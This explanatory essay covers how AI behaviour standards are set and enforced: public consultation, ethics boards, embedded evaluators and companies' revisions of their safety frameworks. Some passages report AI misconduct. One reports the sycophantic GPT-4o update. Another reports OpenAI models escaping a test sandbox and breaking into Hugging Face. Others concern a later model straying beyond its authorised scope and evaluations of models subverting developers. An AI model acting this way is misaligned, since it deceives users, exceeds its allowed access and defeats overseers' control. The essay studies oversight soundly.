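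In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the constitution will need frequent changes but thinks the process for making them is unsettled. He suggests that Anthropic always consult Askell, the constitution's main author, and the latest version of Claude Opus about a change, and say so publicly if it overrides either of them. This would give Askell some protection against pressure from the rest of the company, but not a veto. Anthropic acknowledges such pressure, writing in the constitution that competition, commercial needs and limited time shape its treatment of Claude, and that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution.

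Seventeen outsiders gave detailed comments on the constitution, among them the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, the philosopher Will MacAskill and a Catholic bishop, Paul Tighe. Others criticised it after publication. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, want Anthropic to define its ethical terms by reference to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would tie part of the standard to a text that Anthropic can't rewrite. For now, Anthropic would still have to decide what the declaration implies for a conversation with a chatbot.

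### Google DeepMind's hidden tests

Google DeepMind's technical report on the Gemini 1.5 models (2024) describes two kinds of safety test. The developers run one kind while building the models, to track their progress. A group outside the development team runs the other kind at major milestones, using test data the developers don't see, and gives them only general findings.

Under this arrangement, the builders would have learned that their chatbot was weak on suicide plans, but they couldn't have picked out 51 of the 60 failures as ambiguous. The assessors still work for Google, so they resemble IEEE's internal checkers. Hiding the test also doesn't determine who writes the policy it measures.

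### Asking the public

In *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI gave the public two weeks to comment on the first version. It later ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people to prepare for broader consultation, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In August 2025 it reported a larger exercise called collective alignment, in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI compared the rankings with what the Spec would recommend and found that they mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI drafted possible changes to the Spec, then adopted some and declined or postponed others.

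Anthropic had tried something more ambitious in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 Americans used an online platform called Polis to vote on statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. The researchers collected the statements with broad support, removed duplicates, and rewrote the rest as principles they could use in training. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution at the time. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

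The researchers then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. People with no stake in a launch had written most of its standard before anyone trained it. However, it was a research model, and the exercise had little lasting effect on Anthropic's commercial models. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights.

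In these projects, the companies also chose the questions and participants, and had to turn many opinions into usable rules. These choices can matter as much as the votes. For example, if the chatbot company asked the public whether the chatbot should give a helpline number to people at risk, nearly everyone would say yes, but the company would learn nothing about their views on the pass mark or song lyrics.

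Carlsmith thinks elected governments express the democratic will better than a focus group or a panel of experts. He adds that even full American democratic control of AI constitutions would leave out people in other countries whom the models affect.

### Ethics boards and a government commission

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices for a company that wants a board to give it outside advice: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it reaches decisions and whether these bind the company, and what resources it has. Three earlier company boards and one government commission differed widely on these points.

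| Body | Its job | Its power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Advise on difficult questions about Google's AI | None over decisions | Google dissolved it about a week after announcing it |
| DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers, from 2016 | Examine the company's work with hospitals | Could commission reviews and publish criticism | It ended after the health team's move to Google, announced in 2018 |
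| Axon's AI ethics board, from 2018 | Advise a police equipment maker on new products | Could publish advice, but not stop a product | Nine members resigned in 2022 |
| German commission on automated driving, 2016–17 | Write ethical rules for an industry | Advised the government, which could legislate | It published 20 rules, and parliament later made one of the main ones law |

Google dropped its council before it had met because of a dispute over its membership. More than 2,000 employees had objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration.

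DeepMind Health's reviewers were unpaid, which removed one reason to please the company, and they had money to hire experts, whom they used to examine data security. They assessed the company's work more than they set standards for it, and they published two annual reports that included criticism. But their mandate came from DeepMind, and it ended when the company reorganised. A panel with its own budget still lacks financial independence if the company can shut it down.

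Axon's ethics board influenced a company standard in 2019, when it advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. In 2022 the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers, the company's electric stun weapons. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway, to stop attackers in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board had set a limit before the company built the product, but its members could enforce it only by resigning.

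The German commission is the clearest example of outsiders setting a standard. The transport ministry appointed 14 people under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the constitutional court. They included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and people from companies, so carmakers could influence the rules but not control them. One rule forbids a car in an unavoidable accident from choosing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. A 2021 German law contains a similar ban for driverless cars, and a carmaker that fails a test can't change the law.

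The commission also held that no one can standardise in advance the answer to a true dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, because it depends too much on the particular situation. It prohibited setting victims off against each other, but allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. A programmer might reasonably ask how to reduce injuries without setting victims off against each other. The trolley program of Highstead and colleagues, which sends the tram towards fewer people, could break or satisfy the rule, depending on how one reads it. The builders would have to ask the standard-setters which reading is correct, but the commission had finished its work.

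### Outside assessors move in

AI companies have been more willing to let outsiders check their models. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, so each company's models faced some tests that its own builders hadn't written. But the tests came from a competitor with similar methods and covered models already on sale.

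On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month both companies, with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. The Accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. The signatories took on no legal duty and keep the right to choose their own standards.

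Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out its promise. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received company laptops, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. The evaluators don't get customer data, confidential legal advice or, in general, details of the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

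Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. The company can only require METR to black out information in narrow categories the two agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks Anthropic has blacked out too much, it can say so publicly. Agreeing on the categories first keeps Anthropic from adding a new one after reading a draft that embarrasses it.

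Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, the only one to have reached the highest of three levels described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and do not need permission to publish.

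If METR had worked inside the chatbot company, it could have read the memo about ambiguous conversations, checked whether anyone had looked for ambiguity among the 940 passes, and told the public that the score was 94% before the builders removed 51 failures. The builders would then have taken a much bigger risk by making their argument. But no term reported so far would have let METR put the 51 conversations back into the test or stop the launch.

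Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them, while six people at an AI company would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, which writes rules and can punish a bank that breaks them, whereas METR's team can only publish.

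The METR team works alongside the people it assesses, which may make it somewhat less technically independent but should get its findings to the developers sooner. METR keeps the team apart from METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects, which protects Anthropic's secrets and perhaps also the team's judgement.

Money is a more obvious problem with Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business. Anthropic's own criteria for assessing its most advanced models include the evaluator's financial independence, and it's hard to see how Accenture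 meets them. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profit organisations that would use their own funding.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but it can't ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The rule for conversations with staff is stricter, and Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's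 pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

The rule about conversations matters more because OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. According to the company, they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account. Whoever is right, an assessor who depends on staff to explain what the documents leave out will learn less if the staff think talking could get them fired.

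Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's assessors will have to decide what counts as an attempt at subversion, so they will set part of the standard as they apply it. But the four claims leave out most of what the Model Spec covers, such as how a model should advise a suicidal user.

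## What happened when AI companies' own limits were tested

AI companies have published limits on their own models since 2023, and some of those limits have become hard to keep. The companies' responses are the closest thing in AI development to a natural test of standards set in advance. The test is weak because nobody can observe how the same company would have behaved without the limit.

Most of the limits come from frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board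 committee provides oversight. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under the 2024 version, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, two executives propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

When a company departs from or rewrites one of its limits, three questions help distinguish a correction from an excuse: whether the reason was new or already on record, whether the change does more than make the limit easier to meet, and whether anyone besides the builders made the decision.

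| Case | Limit beforehand, and who wrote it | What put it under pressure | Decision | Change of wording | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The Model Spec, by OpenAI staff, discouraged sycophancy | Some expert testers had doubts, but users liked the model | OpenAI launched it and withdrew it within days | None to the rule, but behaviour problems can now block a launch | It had relied too much on users' approval |
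| Clause on competitors, April 2025 | OpenAI's own safeguards for dangerous models | No result on record, only the prospect of careless competitors | OpenAI gave itself an exception | A new clause with conditions | A competitor's release could raise the risk whatever OpenAI did |
| Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Anthropic's policy excluded only one narrow class of insider | The coming launch of Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic launched it under the standard | The policy excluded more insiders | Anthropic called the change minor |
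| Anthropic's pause pledge, February 2026 | Anthropic's policy ruled out training or releasing dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Competition, and models close to a threshold | Anthropic dropped the pledge | Its own plans became separate from its advice to the industry | Pausing alone could leave the least careful companies in front |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | OpenAI's framework required a halt at Critical until OpenAI had specified safeguards | Astra's results in hacking tests | OpenAI paused some training, then released Astra with limits on hacking | None to the threshold, but OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework | New safeguards had reduced the risk enough |
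| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI had asked for stronger evidence of alignment since August | The model fell short in internal tests | OpenAI shelved the October release | Unknown | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem in early use, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

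OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But none of the company's pre-launch tests measured it, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The results of its other behaviour tests looked good, as did those of an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly raise sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

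The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the update on, and its A/B tests count the same kind of rating, so a model that has learned to please people will do well in them. Testing the model on ten times as many users would probably have produced an equally good result.

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give these measurements more weight than the testers' judgment. That is easier to say in hindsight. The testers couldn't name what was wrong, and a company that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little. They were OpenAI employees who knew the Model Spec well, not independent assessors, but they came closer to identifying the fault than any of the measurements did. OpenAI describes no rule for weighing their doubts against users' approval, so it seems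 to have decided how to weigh them after it knew that approval favoured a launch.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. These changes respond to a real failure and make launching harder, so they don't look like an excuse. But OpenAI itself still decides whether an impression is serious enough to block a launch.

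### An exception for careless competitors

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in the same month as the GPT-4o update. It added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the clause among the framework's improvements.

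OpenAI wrote this exception before it needed one, when it believed that none of its models could yet pose severe risks. An exception with published conditions is better than one that executives improvise during a launch. But the clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards without committing it to raise them when a competitor adopts stronger ones, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

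The reasoning works fairly well for misuse. If criminals can already get help with hacking from a competitor's model, they gain little when OpenAI's model becomes slightly less strict. It works less well for a model that causes harm on its own, since a badly guarded model elsewhere doesn't make OpenAI's any less likely to break into someone's computers. The clause also means that one company's weak safeguards can justify weaker ones at other companies. Suppose three companies with identical clauses each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases a similar model that blocks 80%. Each of the three could lower its rate to just above 80% if it judged that this would barely add to the overall risk.

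*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also measured risk partly against their competitors, and warned that companies could weaken their standards together. It reports the opposing argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

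In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) would have rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion needs a response from society as a whole and doesn't fit the revised framework's definition of severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider response doesn't excuse OpenAI from making its own. In OpenAI's favour, it applied its new criteria to every category. But it published the criteria together with its decision to drop persuasion, so outsiders can't tell which it settled on first.

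### Anthropic's insiders and its pause pledge

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The standard sets out which thieves Anthropic must be able to keep away from a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a government's control. The change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

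Anthropic already knew in 2024 that it employed skilled people with access to its models, and the change made the standard easier to meet just before it first applied. Anthropic could answer that the standard was never meant to stop its own experts. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly supports this, since it recommends protection against malicious insiders with full access only for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, a much higher level of ability. But Anthropic wrote that text a year after the change. If Anthropic followed its usual procedure, the board and the Trust gave the change some outside scrutiny, though the chief executive who proposes such changes also runs the company that wants the launch.

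The rest of Anthropic's log is more mixed. A 2024 review found that the company had finished a round of tests three days late, and Anthropic then extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It also found that it couldn't design tests in one area to guarantee a promised safety margin, and rewrote the policy to say so. But in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons, and in April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. Those last two changes suggest that Anthropic wasn't revising its policy only to make compliance easier.

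The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet.

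Anthropic's 2025 policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if another company went ahead without equivalent ones, as Stelling and colleagues point out, so competition alone doesn't explain why it needed to drop the pledge. The outlook for cooperation had changed. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models became this capable, the dangers would be obvious and it could work with governments on safeguards that one company can't manage alone. After two and a half years, it judged that only some parts of its plan had worked. It also said the old policy had led it to build stronger safeguards, including those that ASL-3 required. This is direct testimony that a limit set in advance changed what a company did, although it comes from the company itself.

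Anthropic's models were also getting close to one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do this, but that ruling it out had become harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Although Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 didn't cross it, the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

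The new policy weakened the promise to pause but made the reporting requirements stricter. Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports, and it aims to have outsiders review them. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained the change at length, which other companies have often failed to do. Anthropic also writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate, but it hasn't given any third party that power over its own releases.

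### Whether OpenAI had already crossed a red line

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks of every severity without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

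In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills. They used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Several safety experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) said this looked like a Critical model. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the models kept up the attack over a weekend, tried several routes and combined several unknown flaws. OpenAI didn't directly answer whether it was one, and promised a technical report.

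Johnson also gave the best argument for OpenAI's side, which is that the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this breach may not have included the most severe. One breach doesn't show that a model can attack many systems. The second way to qualify as Critical fits the events better, but OpenAI could still dispute whether Hugging Face was well protected or whether the attack was new. When OpenAI later named Astra as its first Critical model, it said Astra had played no part in the breach, so it evidently judged that the models involved were below the threshold.

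A similar dispute had begun in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach the High level for hacking. Critics claimed that OpenAI had failed to add required protections against a model acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that these were required only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. The framework supports both readings. Its description of the risk mentions hacking "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but its list of required safeguards, in the next column of the same table, doesn't include that condition.

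OpenAI may have intended this reading when it wrote the table. But it explained the reading publicly only after a model had reached the threshold, it chose the reading that required less of the company, and nobody outside the company was responsible for deciding which reading was right. When a standard set in advance uses words such as "many" and "novel", someone has to decide how they apply, just as the chatbot company needed someone to decide whether a song lyric counts as a suicide plan.

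### GPT-6 Astra and the missing Critical standard

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework had defined Critical hacking ability in some detail but hadn't said what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already noted that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

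On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model then in development. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some training, an indefinite hold on the largest planned training run, and stricter rules for isolating and monitoring models. It described the update to the framework as still to come. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, at first allowing only a small group of testers to use it for advanced hacking work.

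OpenAI kept to its threshold. It left the definition of Critical essentially unchanged and applied it to its own flagship model, which led to weeks of delay and to monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI never mentioned its exception for competitors in its account of the pause or its account of Astra. This is the best evidence in the six cases that a company will keep to a threshold it set in advance. The evidence would be stronger if the Hugging Face breach hadn't happened a few weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as insisting that its new measures were more than a reaction to the breach, but a company under that much scrutiny might have slowed down even without a framework.

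OpenAI decided what safeguards a Critical model needed when it already had one and wanted to release it. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of whether it could be tricked into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements on the previous model, but OpenAI had published no pass mark, so nobody outside the company can say whether 91.5% would have counted as a pass in July. Separate systems watch for whatever the model fails to refuse, and each of those would also need a pass mark.

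Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on when the promise began to apply. In August it paused much of its work on Astra but continued training and tests that met the new security rules. On a strict reading, all development should have stopped once Critical ability looked likely. But OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September, after it had put the safeguards in place, so no model was ever formally designated Critical without them. A company can therefore decide when a required halt begins if it controls the timing of the designation.

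After the release, OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests. It recorded the change in a note dated 22 September and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix (OpenAI, 2026). Dated notes like this show readers that a test changed after the model was tested.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported that it did so because the model did not stay reliably within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This is the only one of the six cases in which a company gave up a planned release before the public had used the model. Outsiders would need to know what test result OpenAI required, and when it set that requirement, to tell whether it was following a standard set in advance. Two of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test in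 July, and the company may instead have been unwilling to risk another escape.

### Badly drawn thresholds and the question of motive

Companies say that they drew their early thresholds badly because they had little information, and some of their examples are convincing. OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels in its first framework because they played no part in its work. One of Anthropic's thresholds referred to AI doubling the rate of progress. This could mean that researchers would get twice as much done, or that models would improve twice as fast, which is much harder to achieve. Anthropic clarified that it meant the second. It now says that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead.

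This resembles the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues found among people grading answers. It is a good reason to let companies revise their thresholds, but not to let them approve their own revisions. Badly set thresholds should turn out too lax about as often as too strict, unless the people who set them leaned one way, so honest corrections should loosen some thresholds and tighten others.

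Two other companies' revisions fit that pattern less well. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. The earlier one gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, while the later one refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI first promised to notify law enforcement immediately, then changed this to say that it may do so. Neither company clearly justified these changes. Stelling and colleagues list only the changes that lowered a score, so their list can't be used to judge how often the companies tightened something else.

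Events at xAI look most like those at the chatbot company. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds.

The public record can't establish why a company revised a limit. Published versions show the wording and the date, but not the drafts, the alternatives that staff rejected or when someone first proposed the change. A company that wants to launch a model has a reason to look for faults in the limit, but applying a limit for the first time is also the best way to discover faults that were already there. Either explanation fits a revision shortly before or after a launch. If Kunda is right that motivated reasoners keep an illusion of objectivity, even the people involved may not know their own motives.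 Outside evaluators with access to internal documents could at least compare the dates of the first test results and the first proposed change.

### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Six cases at a few companies could be unusual. In a broader study in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept.

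The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion, then took weighted averages across four equally important areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" act. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, and two others checked it.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could have promised much more using existing practices alone.

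Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used discretionary phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about drastic steps like pausing development. No company scored above 50% for its commitment to halt if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic, one of the four that scored 50%, has since dropped its pledge. xAI, another of the four, wrote that it may temporarily shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". No company set numerical requirements for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model, so OpenAI had no requirement to compare its 91.5% for Astra with.

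Companies have some reason to keep discretion, since nobody knows yet which safeguards will work. But the law may also give them a reason to stay vague. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and vague commitments, such as a promise to do what seems appropriate, are hard to violate.

Internal oversight was weaker still. Only Anthropic had something like an executive risk officer, and it was unclear whether that person made decisions or challenged other people's. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI scored well for its Safety Advisory Group and for a board committee that can reverse decisions, but it lost marks because its leadership can decide without the advisory group. Only Naver, a South Korean company, matched OpenAI on board oversight.

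These scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the promised report on test results. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. SaferAI deliberately made its benchmark more demanding than any current industry practice. Anthropic's scores are for its 2025 policy.

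All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Anthropic has since met part of it through an October 2026 agreement with METR that limits in advance what the company can redact.

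## What ethics staff and engineers report

A company's published framework doesn't show how much power its ethics staff have when a product is about to launch, so several groups of researchers have asked the staff. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studies people who "own" ethics at technology companies, meaning that they oversee it across departments. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines what helps and hinders people who work on fairness and accountability in AI. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines how ethics staff persuade product teams to act on their advice. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) draws on later interviews with similar staff.

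| Study | Whom the researchers interviewed | When | How they found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people at companies with over 1,000 employees and offices in California | Not stated | Not stated |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people in 19 organisations, most of them in the US | Late 2019 | Contacts and referrals |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, 21 of them focused on ethics | Around 2022 | Public events, LinkedIn and referrals |
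| *Minimum Viable Ethics* | 26 ethics professionals at 8 companies, all in the US | February to July 2023 | Partly through LinkedIn searches |

The samples are small and probably not typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so people at the most secretive companies are likely to be missing. All the interviews took place before OpenAI published its Model Spec and before it reorganised its safety staff in 2025 and 2026, so they can't show how much power such staff have now.

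### What ethics staff can do

Ethics staff mostly advise. Those in Ali and colleagues' study generally couldn't require a change before a launch, and a former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support her team if it got in the way of a launch. Some staff therefore relied on tact. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

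Eleven of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed did ethics work in addition to their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Contractors and volunteers still played a large part in 2023, according to *Minimum Viable Ethics*, because ethics teams were new and small.

Organisations don't always follow formal advice from auditors either. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the organisation didn't carry out. But one such recommendation was enough for an auditor to be counted, and some of the recommendations may have been poor.

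A small minority of Ali and colleagues' participants said their companies had begun to require an impact assessment at the start of development. A committee then had to approve any product that the assessment classed as a "sensitive use". These participants usually liked the arrangement.

A right to stop a product was mostly something people hoped for. Rakova and colleagues recommend one, based on a workshop they held at a machine-learning conference rather than on their interviews. Several groups at the workshop wanted employees, committees and board members to be able to end a project without being overruled. The attendees had chosen to come because they cared about responsible AI.

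Ethics staff also had trouble setting requirements, even when engineers asked for them. A participant in Ali and colleagues' study recommended software that shows how well a model works for different groups of people. The engineers wanted to know in advance what score to aim for: "Is it 80%? 85%?" Such questions often had no clear answer, because the law set no standard and people disagreed about what fairness meant.

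### What their influence depends on

Product managers controlled the time and money for ethics work at many of the companies Ali and colleagues studied, while senior leaders set launch dates to impress investors. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious objection would mean a delay or rushed last-minute work. The staff said things went better when they joined while a product was still an idea.

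This fits the argument for setting standards early, but the teams that asked for early advice may also have been the most willing to take it. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff worked most closely with people who already cared and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. The interviews can't separate the effect of starting early from that of having a willing team.

Company targets also mattered. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing users down. He never saw evidence that strong. The product could go ahead unless ethics staff proved it harmed the business. A standard set in advance would instead require the builders to show that the product was acceptable. Metcalf and colleagues heard that engineers sometimes decided whether a possible harm was realistic,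 because they knew the technology best. This let them dismiss concerns about their own work.

Influence built on personal relationships is easily lost. The same intern had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. Metcalf and colleagues found that companies were unsure whether ethics staff should report to a technology executive or to someone such as the chief executive or chief lawyer. A technology executive may be easier to reach during development, but is more likely to be responsible for the product.

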